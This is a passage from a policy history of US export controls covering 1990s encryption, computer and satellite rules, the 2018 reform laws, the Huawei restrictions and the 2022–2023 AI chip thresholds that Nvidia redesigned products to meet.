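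The change strengthened the firms' argument about foreign availability, because a competitor in an allied country could now legally take an order that Washington refused. *Trading with the Enemy* (Meijer 2016), a history of American controls on China based on 199 interviews, concluded that the United States could no longer contain China's military technology as it had the Soviet Union's. In Washington, the book describes a Run Faster camp, which thought the United States should stay ahead by selling its technology and putting the profits into the next generation. The other camp, the Control Hawks, wanted to deny China the technology.

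The political scientist Alter (2025) writes in *U.S. Export Controls Across Time* that Meijer places the hawks mainly in Congress, with some support in think tanks and among career and former Pentagon officials. Businesses favoured the same policies as Run Faster, but mostly for commercial reasons. Alter thinks this division makes it too easy to accuse anyone who favours trade of putting profits before security. Supporters of détente had also believed that trade would make the country safer, and Alter thinks the Run Faster case largely repackages older arguments.

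### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Each bit added to the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. Until 1996 the United States classed encryption products as munitions, so exporters needed State Department approval for each product and customer. But software companies often sold through resellers and did not know who the final customers were. Munitions law took no account of whether a refusal would keep the product from the buyer.

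In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed to faster approval for some products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month. The same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years to break a 56-bit key, the length used in the government's standard. Even 40-bit keys could cause trouble for the NSA if enough people used them, because its equipment had only a fraction of a second to select which messages to record.

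The export rules also weakened encryption inside the United States. Diffie and Landau, who worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems and so had an interest in the dispute, write that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Many companies did not want to pay for two versions of a product, so they sold the weaker export version at home too. Diffie and Landau believe the government came to value the controls at least as much for this domestic effect as for the foreign one.

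In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key while the government kept a copy of the key. The plan was not an export control, but officials later offered looser export rules to firms that built similar access into their software. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a think-tank paper that favours strong encryption, describes the plan's opponents, who included computer companies, privacy groups, cryptographers and politicians of both parties. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw that could let users block the government's access. Few customers wanted the chip anyway, and the project failed.

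Opponents of the export rules also went to court. The State Department had told an engineer, Phil Karn, that he could export a cryptography textbook but not a disk containing the computer code printed in it. A judge dismissed Karn's challenge in 1996. Federal prosecutors investigated Philip Zimmermann, who wrote a free email encryption program called PGP, after copies spread abroad, but they dropped the case without explanation. MIT Press published PGP's code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government took no action.

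Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, argued that code was speech and that the First Amendment protected its publication. He won in two federal courts. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government changed the export rules before the rehearing. The Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether the government may require a licence to publish code.

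The Clinton administration retreated from its encryption export controls in stages. In late 1996 it moved most encryption products to the Commerce Department and let firms export 56-bit products fairly freely for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. It dropped that condition in September 1998, but by then customers wanted 128-bit encryption. That December it persuaded the other Wassenaar members to exempt mass-market products of up to 64 bits from controls, which implied that they would control anything stronger. Reports that ECHELON, an American and British surveillance network, was intercepting commercial communications gave European governments their own reasons to want strong encryption, and they became less cooperative.

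By 1999 a bill to lift most of the controls had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority but 32 short of the two thirds needed to override the administration's promised veto. In September the administration announced that it would make similar changes itself, which let it keep the power to alter the rules later. Vice President Al Gore was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. The intelligence agencies had also become less committed to the controls. The administration had defended the controls by citing terrorists and drug dealers, and its proposals had shifted from what the NSA wanted towards what the police needed.

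The new rules of January 2000 let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a single government review. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000), foreign employees of American computer companies no longer needed a licence to work on encryption in the United States. The rules kept tighter controls on sales to foreign governments and on equipment that protects large communications networks. National networks were the main target of American interception, so the NSA kept the controls that probably mattered most to it. In June 2000 the European Union ended encryption controls among its members and close partners, and the United States made similar changes a month later.

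The industry's estimates of its losses were rough. The Economic Strategy Institute, a research group, predicted in 1998 that the controls would cost between 35 and 95 billion dollars over five years. Researchers at George Washington University produced better evidence against the controls in June 1999, when they found more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries. On average, the products were as good as American ones. A foreign army or criminal group could therefore get strong encryption easily. The controls still slowed its spread among ordinary users, who took whatever came with their software. The controls also left security flaws. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force many websites and devices to use the weak keys that companies had created for export in the 1990s.

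### Computers

The government regulated computers by speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Rules introduced in January 1996 divided countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan could buy any machine without a licence, and countries such as Iran and Libya could buy almost none. China and Russia were in the third tier, where military buyers needed a licence at 2,000 MTOPS and civilian buyers above 7,000.

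News emerged in 1997 that American computers had reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories. Congress responded by requiring firms to notify the Commerce Department before they sent any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. It also required the president to justify future increases in the limits. These steps stopped few sales. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, counted 4,092 computers that the government approved for export to such countries between November 1997 and August 1999. Nearly half were for China, and only 141 of the total needed a licence.

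Ordinary machines soon passed the limits. By October 1999 a single Motorola G4 processor, the type in Apple's new desktop computers, ran at 2,469 MTOPS, above the military limit. A server with eight of Intel's Pentium III Xeon processors reached 8,983, above the civilian limit. President Clinton had already announced in July that the limits would rise to 6,500 for military users and 12,300 for civilian ones. Intel estimated that machines with four and eight of its next Xeon processors, due a year later, would run at 6,250 and 12,251, just under the new limits.

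The government went on raising the limits, and in 2000 it dropped the separate figure for military buyers. These were some of the steps for China and Russia:

| Date | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

In the two and a half years to January 2002, the limit doubled about every eight months, while Intel's eight-processor machines were improving at a rate that would have doubled their speed in about 20 months. This rough comparison suggests that the government was at first catching up with the market but eventually moved ahead of it.

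The 2002 increase in the limit on computer exports followed a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. The Bush administration told Congress that machines close to the new limit would be widely available by early 2002 and named ten companies as producers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of them, Unisys, was making such a machine. Commerce officials said they had not studied foreign availability because the industry had made its case informally. The administration had also not obtained the other Wassenaar members' agreement, and State Department officials worried that this would make it harder to win their support on other controls.

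In its 1999 report to Congress, the Clinton White House accepted that computers of every speed had important military uses. It argued that machines below the new limits were too common to control, and made the Run Faster argument that national security depended on a strong American computer industry. The GAO objected that the White House had not made the legally required assessment of how military use of these computers would affect American security.

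Foreign competition was also weaker than the White House implied. American companies and their partners dominated the market for most high performance computers, with Japan the main exception. The better argument for raising the limits was that buyers could assemble fast machines from American parts, because the government let firms ship processors of up to 1,900 MTOPS directly to civilian customers in China and Russia.

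Buyers could also link many slower computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) judged the whole control system ineffective for this reason, but a Pentagon analysis the next year concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a single powerful machine. Both judgements may be partly right, because clusters handle some calculations well and others badly. If so, the controls could still have denied China some computing capability in 2002, when the government decided to stop withholding it.

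### Satellites

Satellite makers had less success. Their products had also been on the munitions list for most of the period since 1976, though Reagan agreed in 1988 to let American satellites fly on Chinese rockets. After the Tiananmen Square killings, each launch needed a presidential waiver. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket failed while carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral. An insurance broker would not arrange cover for further launches without an explanation of the failure, so the Chinese launch company invited engineers from Loral and another American maker, Hughes, to join its review, in which no American officials took part.

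That year the Clinton administration moved commercial satellites to the Commerce Department, which made them easier to export. Two years later the launches became a national scandal. Critics feared that the engineers' advice about the rocket would also help China build better missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *China Flap Could Hurt High-Tech Exporters* described an unlikely alliance of liberals such as Nancy Pelosi, defence hawks such as Duncan Hunter and social conservatives. A House select committee under Christopher Cox investigated the launches and the export of computers and machine tools to China.

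In 1998, with the inquiries still under way, Congress passed a law that returned export control of all satellites and their parts to the State Department from the following March. It also removed the president's power to change their classification. The two companies later paid heavy fines. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, points out that their violations mainly concerned information about the rocket, which the Commerce Department's satellite licences did not cover. It is therefore doubtful that moving satellites to Commerce caused the breach, though several members of Congress blamed the move.

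Satellites and other space items became the only dual-use products that American law required officials to treat as arms. The arms export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), covered any part that a firm had modified for a satellite, and they still applied if a foreign buyer resold it. The rules also affected people outside the satellite business. Stanford University gave up plans to launch a student-built satellite on a Russian rocket because it would have had to register as an arms exporter (Los Angeles Times, 2000).

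American makers soon lost business. Their share of the world market for commercial satellites was 45 percent in 2000, compared with a ten-year average of 75 percent, according to a study by the Satellite Industry Association and a consulting firm that TerraDaily reported. Manufacturers in California won 13 orders that year and European firms won 16. The study blamed the export rules and European competition. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*, the State Department pointed to competition and to technical faults in American satellites.

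Hoffner makes the strongest case against blaming the rule. By the measure government studies used, the American share of satellite revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05. But firms count a satellite's revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the sale. Much of the 1996–98 revenue therefore came from satellites ordered earlier in the decade, when the munitions rules also applied. The fall came during the collapse of the telecommunications boom, which bankrupted the satellite companies Iridium and Globalstar. By 2013 the American share had reached 69 percent, although the rule was still in force.

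The recovery contradicts a common belief among exporters. In 2011 William Reinsch, a trade group leader who had previously headed export controls at the Commerce Department, described the market share as "permanently lost" (Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011)). Exporters also pointed to "ITAR-free" satellites, which the French company Alcatel began to market in 2002 as containing no American parts that needed a licence. The Space Review reported that Alcatel's market share had doubled to over 20 percent by 2004. But the first of these satellites was launched only in 2005, so they cannot have contributed to a share measured by revenue. The best-selling model later turned out to contain American parts that the suppliers had exported without the necessary licences.

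The rule cost American firms some sales. In a survey by the Air Force Research Laboratory, space companies reported losing 2.35 billion dollars in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 because of licensing problems. That was about 1 percent of the industry's revenue but 17 percent of its foreign sales. The companies wanted looser rules, so they had reason to estimate high. The rule was probably a real burden on exporters but only a minor cause of the fall in market share.

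In 2012 the Obama administration asked Congress to change the law. The *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), by the Departments of Defense and State, found that controlling widely available satellites as munitions brought "no noticeable benefit to national security." Other countries sold similar products with fewer restrictions. The two departments still wanted the Commerce Department to license these satellites, because a country with little experience in space could use them for basic military communications, imaging or jamming.

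Congress repealed the 1998 provision with a law that President Obama signed in January 2013, and export control of most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department in 2014. The ban on sales to China remained, and it covered foreign satellites with any American content. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce official in charge of the reform, said keeping this ban was one of the legal conditions Congress had set. China had been the main market for ITAR-free satellites, so European firms that wanted to sell there still had a reason to avoid American parts.

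### Why the satellite rule lasted

| | Encryption | Computers | Satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of copying | Anyone could copy the code | Buyers could assemble machines from parts | Few countries could build a good one |
| Foreign suppliers | More than 500 | Few, mostly Japanese | Several, mostly European |
| Commercial market | Most computer users | Businesses worldwide | A few dozen orders a year |
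| Scandal | ECHELON, which embarrassed the government | American machines in Russian weapons laboratories | Help with Chinese rockets |
| Result | Mostly free by 2000 | Limits rose until 2002 and beyond | Munitions rules until 2014 |

Foreign availability had little effect on whether these controls survived, though it can make a control useless. Computer makers had little foreign competition and still got their limits raised, while satellite makers had strong European rivals and stayed under the munitions rules for 15 years.

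How easily a technology could be copied better explains whether it could be restricted. Once people abroad had downloaded PGP, it could not be recalled, and prosecuting its author would not have changed that. The same is true of open-weight AI models today. Satellites were easier to control because they could not be downloaded. Computers were somewhere in between, because foreign buyers could obtain the parts but still needed skill to make them work together.

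The size of the market also mattered. Olson's theory predicts that a small group like the satellite makers should organise easily, but they lost. They sold a few expensive products to a few customers, and most voters would not have noticed if those sales had gone to France. The encryption companies had millions of customers who wanted the same thing they did, as well as privacy groups and academics who would campaign for it. Computers were important enough to the economy that the White House treated the industry's success as a security interest.

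The satellite scandal fits Culpepper's theory that public attention weakens business. Encryption fits less well, because it also attracted a great deal of attention and the firms won. The public argument was largely about the government reading private messages, so attention helped the companies. Computers had their own scandal, and the Cox committee examined them together with satellites, yet the limits kept rising.

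The most important difference between the computer and satellite rules was probably who could change them. Congress asked the president to justify changes to the computer rules, and did little when the GAO found his justification inadequate. But Congress wrote the classification of satellites into law, so even a president with the support of the Pentagon and the State Department could not loosen the rule without another vote. This fits poorly with Mastanduno's account of a strong executive, because the executive wanted to help the exporters and Congress stopped it for more than a decade.

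The attacks of 11 September 2001 did not bring the encryption controls back. Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls a few weeks later. According to a later update of Diffie and Landau's paper, neither the Bush administration nor any other member of Congress joined him, and he quietly dropped the idea.

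## The 2018 laws and the Huawei restrictions, 2018 to 2021

The Export Administration Act of 1979, the main American law on dual-use exports, expired in 2001. For the next 17 years, presidents kept the controls in force through emergency orders renewed every year. Congress ended this arrangement in August 2018, largely because of China. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, China shares technology, people and facilities between its civilian economy and its armed forces, so a sale to a civilian company may end up supplying the military.

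Congress passed two laws that month as part of the annual defence bill. The Export Control Reform Act gave the controls a permanent legal basis. It had wide support, with 87 votes in the Senate and 351 in the House, according to the economist Chad Bown (2020) in *Export Controls: America's Other National Security Threat*. The act also makes BIS hard to sue, because Congress exempted the Entity List from the usual legal test of whether an agency has acted arbitrarily. The Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee said in a 2024 report that it knew of no Chinese company that had ever won a court case over its listing.

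The other law, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, strengthened the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of departments, led by the Treasury, that screens foreign purchases of American companies. Its first draft would also have let CFIUS screen what American companies did abroad.

### The dispute over joint ventures

Senators John Cornyn, a Republican, and Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat, introduced the investment bill in November 2017. The *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2017* (2017), as printed in the Congressional Record, covered any American "critical technology company" that gave a foreign partner both intellectual property and related support "through any type of arrangement, such as a joint venture." It exempted ordinary customer relationships without defining them. CFIUS could also exempt deals that involved allied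 countries or that other laws already covered well enough.

Cornyn explained the reason for the clause at a hearing in January 2018, printed in the Senate Banking Committee's *CFIUS Reform* (2019). He said that China pressed American companies into joint ventures, learned their methods and then reproduced them at home, and that it also looked for technologies too new to be under export controls.

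The legal news site JD Supra reported that General Electric and IBM opposed the clause. Speaking for IBM, Christopher Padilla, a vice president who had once run export controls at the Commerce Department, predicted in *Statement of Christopher Padilla* (2018) that CFIUS's caseload would rise from about 250 a year to thousands or even tens of thousands. He said the clause could cover selling a server with technical support to a bank in Singapore or licensing a database to a Swiss drug company. He added that foreign competitors would face no such review and that three quarters of the world's research spending already took place outside the United States.

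Padilla wanted Congress to rely on export controls instead. Under a little-used rule from 2012, the government could control a new technology immediately while it sought its allies' agreement. He also pointed out that the Pentagon had stopped updating its Militarily Critical Technologies List, which had grown out of the Bucy Report.

Industry was divided, with Oracle and Ericsson supporting the bill. Cornyn told the critics that export controls would remain the first line of defence but had gaps, and that the extra cases were worth the expense. In May 2018, however, committees in both chambers removed the joint-venture clause. The Senate committee replaced it with a new process for controlling "emerging" and "foundational" technologies, according to Covington (2018).

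The final law extended CFIUS's reach inside the United States to some investments that gave a foreigner less than full control of a company, if the company dealt in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. But Akin Gump's *The CFIUS Reform Legislation—FIRRMA—Will Become Law on August 13, 2018* (2018) confirms that the law gave CFIUS no power over outbound investment. Technology transfers through joint ventures therefore remained a matter for export controls, as the American Action Forum's *The Current Status of Reforms to the Foreign Investment Review Process* explains. This was almost exactly what IBM had asked for, and it left BIS responsible for controlling those transfers.

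### Emerging and foundational technologies

Congress had let the administration decide which technologies were emerging or foundational. In November 2018 BIS asked for comments on 14 broad categories, including biotechnology, AI and robotics, with 45 examples ranging from computer vision to "smart dust". In one of the 246 responses, ITIF (2018), a technology policy think tank, urged BIS to consider whether an export was a finished product, a process or intellectual property, and whether the target country could get it elsewhere.

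Few controls followed. Rafaelof (2021), in *Unfinished Business*, a staff paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described the results up to June 2021:

- In January 2020 BIS put a temporary control on AI software for analysing satellite images. It used the 2012 rule that Padilla had recommended, and never said whether the software counted as an emerging technology.
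- In June 2020 it controlled 24 items related to chemical and biological weapons. These came from talks already under way with other governments and seem to have had little to do with the 14 categories.
- In November 2020 it proposed a control on gene-editing software, which was still not final seven months later.
- It did not ask for comments on foundational technologies until August 2020. It suggested none of its own, received 54 responses and published nothing more.

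The House Foreign Affairs Committee found that by January 2024 there were still no controls on foundational technologies. It also quoted Lam Research, a leading American maker of chipmaking equipment, which told investors in 2020 that it needed no licence to sell anything in China. The delay weakened the investment law too, because the unfinished lists were supposed to determine which foreign investors had to notify CFIUS. American AI start-ups received more than $17 billion of foreign investment in 2019 and 2020, and Rafaelof thought a finished list would probably have required some of those investors to notify CFIUS.

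Some former officials blamed the bureau's closeness to exporters. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser under Trump, said BIS struggled to reconcile protecting security with the Commerce Department's job of promoting exports. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, thought the bureau saw itself more as an export promotion agency than as a security regulator. Companies had reason to press for delay because, as Bown notes, they had spent billions on research expecting to sell the results abroad.

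Kevin Wolf, the former Commerce official who had carried out Obama's satellite reform, thought the main difficulty was working out which technologies to restrict. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2021), he explained that officials who want to stop a country from building missiles can ask engineers which parts, software and methods a missile needs, but those who want to preserve American "technology leadership" have no such starting point. Each field contains thousands of variations, and neither Congress nor the Trump administration had said what "national security" meant beyond weapons.

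Wolf also said that if officials reveal too early what they plan to control, companies may move the work abroad before the rule takes effect. But if the United States imposed controls without its allies, buyers could get the same items from other countries, and most allies' laws still covered only items linked to weapons. The 2018 act required the State Department to propose each new control to the international regimes, and required officials to reconsider any control the regimes had not adopted after three years. Jeremy Pelter, then acting head of BIS, told the same commission that he took its criticism seriously but would not abandon work with allies to publish controls faster, according to Export Compliance Daily (2021).

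Wolf was by then a partner in a law firm's trade practice, though he said he spoke only for himself. His account explains why a good list would take years, but not why the expert committee that BIS reorganised in 2018 to help with the list did not meet until May 2020, or why BIS needed two years just to ask what "foundational" meant. Industry pressure does not fully explain the delay either, because firms also disliked not knowing what BIS would control. They probably preferred delay to a broad list, but many would have preferred a short, precise list to both. The vagueness of the task must also have made lobbying easier, since a company could nearly always show that a category such as computer vision included harmless products.

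### Huawei and the foreign factories

While the lists stalled, the administration aimed controls at individual Chinese companies. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American sales to ZTE, a telecoms manufacturer that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Trump was negotiating trade with Xi Jinping, and within a month he ordered the department to find a way to lift the ban, complaining on Twitter of "too many jobs in China lost."

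The restrictions on Huawei, a much larger maker of phones and network equipment, lasted. BIS put the company on the Entity List in May 2019, alleging that it had violated sanctions on Iran, and added dozens of its affiliates in August. *Hard Then, Harder Now* explains that Washington also wanted to keep Huawei's equipment out of 5G mobile networks worldwide.

American suppliers soon found that they could continue some sales. The listing applied only to goods subject to American export law. That law usually did not cover a foreign-made product if controlled American content made up 25 percent or less of its value, and many American chip companies had factories in Asia. In June 2019 the memory-chip maker Micron told investors that it had reviewed the rules and resumed some shipments to Huawei.

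Companies interpreted the rules differently. Micron complained that slow decisions on its licence applications were hurting its sales to China, while several American competitors had decided that their products needed no licence and kept selling. *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concluded that a company's competitive position could depend on how its lawyers read vague guidance.

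To close the gap, officials planned to extend the foreign direct product rule, which applies American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Bown writes that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's most advanced chips, would then have to either stop making those chips to keep buying American equipment, or keep Huawei as a customer and look for equipment in Japan or South Korea.

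The American chip industry feared that foreign manufacturers would choose China. Trump seemed to agree in February 2020, when he attacked "the always used National Security excuse" for blocking exports. The industry's trade association applauded him, but within weeks officials were again working on the rule. In March the association published a study by the Boston Consulting Group, which estimated that American firms could lose tens of billions of dollars in revenue a year.

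BIS issued the rule in May 2020, requiring foreign factories that used American equipment to get a licence to make chips that Huawei had designed. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, so in August BIS extended the rule to nearly all foreign-made chips produced with American technology if Huawei was the buyer or user. The industry's study had assumed that many foreign firms would abandon American suppliers, but TSMC, the most important of those firms, stopped taking Huawei's orders instead.

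This is hard to explain with theories in which either business or the president prevails. The chip industry opposed the extension and had Trump's public support, but his officials adopted it. Companies could still apply for licences.

### What the licences allowed

After August 2020, Huawei's access to chips depended on how officials handled its suppliers' licence applications. They applied a presumption of denial only to items that could support 5G. That November, Qualcomm received a licence to sell 4G phone chips to Huawei.

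The public learned the scale of these approvals in October 2021, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to release figures that it had received in May. A Reuters report in the Deccan Herald gave the totals for November 2020 to April 2021, for Huawei and for SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, which BIS had listed in December 2020:

| | Suppliers to Huawei | Suppliers to SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Licences approved | 113 | 188 |
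| Value | 61 billion dollars | Nearly 42 billion dollars |
| Share of applications approved | 69 percent | More than 90 percent |
| Licences for non-sensitive goods | 80 | 121 |

Reuters had earlier reported that the Trump administration approved $87 billion worth of Huawei licences. The totals may overlap because the six months began before Trump left office.

The dollar values exaggerate what Huawei received. A licence usually lasts four years, so 61 billion dollars comes to about 15 billion a year, and companies use only about half of their licences. The Commerce Department called the figures an "arbitrary snapshot". A former senior official who served in the department under Trump said the policy had kept leading-edge technology from both companies without needless harm to other exports. Most of the licences covered goods that needed approval only because of who was buying them. But 33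 of Huawei's licences were for more sensitive items, and the published totals did not show how much of the 61 billion dollars they accounted for.

Officials had wide discretion in these decisions. Neither the 2018 act nor the regulations define "presumption of denial". The House Foreign Affairs Committee described a case in which a supplier wanted to export controlled technology to a company that BIS had listed over abuses in Xinjiang. Commerce and Defense argued that the export was unrelated to the reason for the listing. The State Department had concerns, but the supplier got its licence. The committee also complained that BIS alone decides how to classify a product, which determines whether the other departments see an application.

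In fiscal year 2019, the BIS official who chairs the Operating Committee decided 179 cases on which the departments disagreed and approved 123 of them, compared with 66 of 112 two years earlier. The chair went against the majority in only 23 of the 179 cases, though the House committee's staff suspected that Commerce was abusing its position. The departments appealed 18 decisions that year, but the staff thought the five-day deadline discouraged appeals.

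A listing can also be narrow, because BIS often names one part of a company but not its affiliates. SenseTime, a Chinese surveillance firm, told investors that its listing had not materially harmed it. Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a buyer backed by the Chinese government, and BIS had still not added Honor to the Entity List as of January 2024.

Culpepper's theory helps explain why companies did better in licensing than in the fight over the rule. Newspapers covered each new restriction on Huawei, and a politician who opposed one risked looking soft on China. Licence applications are confidential, and the people discussing them are mostly officials and the exporters. When the House committee published its figures, Senator Marco Rubio demanded an explanation from President Biden, although Biden had inherited the licensing policy from Trump.

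Even with these licences, the restrictions seriously damaged Huawei. In 2021 its chairman, Eric Xu, expected smartphone revenue to fall by at least 30 to 40 billion dollars that year. The company survived by selling a wider range of products, developing its own technology and writing an operating system to replace Google's. Lind and Mastanduno judge that it came back "arguably stronger".

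## The chip controls of 2022 to 2024 and what they achieved

The Huawei restrictions named a buyer, and a named buyer can avoid them by trading through new companies or selling off a division. In October 2022 the Biden administration instead restricted certain exports to all of China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered the fastest AI chips, computers containing them and some equipment for making advanced chips. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles and to speed up military decisions. It added that military-civil fusion made it harder to tell which products were meant for military use.

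Nvidia had some warning of the October rule, because in August officials had sent it an is-informed letter requiring licences for its two best AI chips, the A100 and the H100. The company then disclosed that about 400 million dollars in quarterly sales were at stake (Fortune, 2023). The October rule applied to every company's chips, with a presumption of denial for most applications, and BIS published no draft for firms to oppose. But the rule exempted deemed exports from the new chip licences, so American companies could keep Chinese engineers working on the restricted designs.

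### Two numbers and a redesigned chip

The rule covered a chip only if it reached two performance thresholds, one of which was for processing. Exporters calculated a chip's processing score by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. This puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, because a chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The threshold was a score of 4,800, which BIS illustrated with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

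The other threshold applied to the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and was set at 600 gigabytes per second in both directions combined. Developers train a large AI model on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, so a chip that calculates quickly but communicates slowly is idle part of the time.

Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 lists 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4 percent over the limit. The sheet also lists 624 trillion for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros, but BIS told exporters to ignore that figure. The A100's data rate was exactly at the threshold of 600, so the chip met both conditions.

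Nvidia responded with the A800, which kept the A100's processing speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. Its score was still 4,992, but it did not meet the second condition, so the new entry did not cover it. A company spokesperson, quoted by The Express Tribune, said the chip met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The second claim mattered legally because the rule also covered chips that a user could reprogram to reach 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia also made a similar version of the H100, the H800.

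The slower links were a modest handicap. By late 2023 Chinese companies were training AI on the H800 without significant problems, according to Tom's Hardware. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s and rewrote its training software to work around the slower links (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). BIS had tried to limit the training of large models by restricting link speed, but good programmers could partly make up for that in software.

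### The 2023 revision

A year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-rate test. Any chip with a score of 4,800 or more now needed a licence regardless of its data rate, and this change alone was enough to restrict the A800. Nvidia could also no longer freely sell the H800 and several other products, including the GeForce RTX 4090 graphics card, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market*.

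A limit based only on each chip's score would let a company sell more chips that were each a little weaker. Nobody had yet needed this workaround, but BIS guarded against it in the revision by adding performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. An A100 measures about 826 square millimetres, so its density is roughly 6.0. If Nvidia cut the design in half, each half would score 2,496, well under 4,800, but its density would still be 6.0. Both halves would need a licence, because the revised rule covered any chip with a density of at least 5.92 and a score of at least 1,600. Quarters would score 1,248 each and escape the rule, but a buyer would need four times as many chips and would have to connect them all.

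A lower tier covered chips of intermediate performance. A data-centre chip fell into it in either of two ways:

- a score from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92;
- a score of at least 1,600, with a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

Sellers could ship chips in this tier to China without a full licence if they first notified BIS, which had 25 days to object. This let officials examine new products before they left the country.

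Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fall below even this tier. It performs 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, so its score is 2,368, which is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 line. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gave the H20's density as 2.9, about 9 percent below the 3.2 line.

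| | A100 | A800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillions of operations per second × bits | 312 × 16 | 312 × 16 | 296 × 8 |
| Processing score | 4,992 | 4,992 | 2,368 |
| Data rate (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 400 | 900 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| Under the 2022 rule | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Under the 2023 rule | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

Nvidia could pass the density test by shipping a large chip with almost half of its processing blocks switched off. The H20 uses the H100 chip with only 78 of its 144 blocks active, and the idle blocks still count towards its area. With the same score, any chip smaller than 740 square millimetres would have had a density above 3.2 and failed. Because BIS no longer restricted the data rate, Nvidia also restored the fast links it had removed from the A800.

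The H20 was also good at inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions, and which the thresholds did not measure. Inference speed usually depends less on arithmetic than on how fast a chip can read from its memory, and the H20 had 96 gigabytes of very fast memory. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, estimated that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was more than 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models. *The H20 Problem*, by IFP, a Washington think tank that favours the controls, explained that BIS had set the limits when inference played a small part in developing advanced AI. Developers later began using inference to generate training data and to let models reason at length before answering, which made the H20 more valuable than officials had expected.

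### Why a published limit invites redesign

Nvidia complied with the rules each time, since a chip that scores 2,368 is legal where the limit is 2,400. Customers pay for performance, so a company that stayed well below the limit would lose orders to one that came just under it. Intel's processors also fell just below the limits on computers in 2000, but in that case the government had raised the limits to suit the processors.

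Graphics cards followed the same pattern. BIS exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres if they scored below 4,800. The RTX 4090 was about 10 percent over, so Nvidia made a 4090D for China that scored 4,707, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20*.

Chips redesigned to fall just within the rules exasperated officials. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, said publicly that if companies redesigned a chip around a cut-off to help China do AI, she would control it "the very next day." But her department did not require a license for the H20 during the rest of Biden's term. If a government changes the cut-off after every new product, it punishes companies for following its rule, and they may reasonably stop trusting the rule.

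The alternative is to keep the standard vague, and firms complained about that too. BIS received 43 sets of comments on the 2022 rule. One commenter thought only a few specialists could understand it and warned that other companies would refuse legitimate orders to be safe. A member of Congress relayed a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American goods. BIS responded by simplifying the formula, naming the affected categories more clearly and giving firms 30 days before most of the 2023 rule took effect. It refused to promise longer notice because six months' warning in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and equipment.

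These concessions concerned wording and timing. BIS still tightened the limits and extended them to many more countries through which chips might reach China, and Nvidia had more success with engineering than with lobbying. The outcome fits Mastanduno's account of a strong executive better than Lindblom's theory, at least while the president and his security officials agreed.

### Memory

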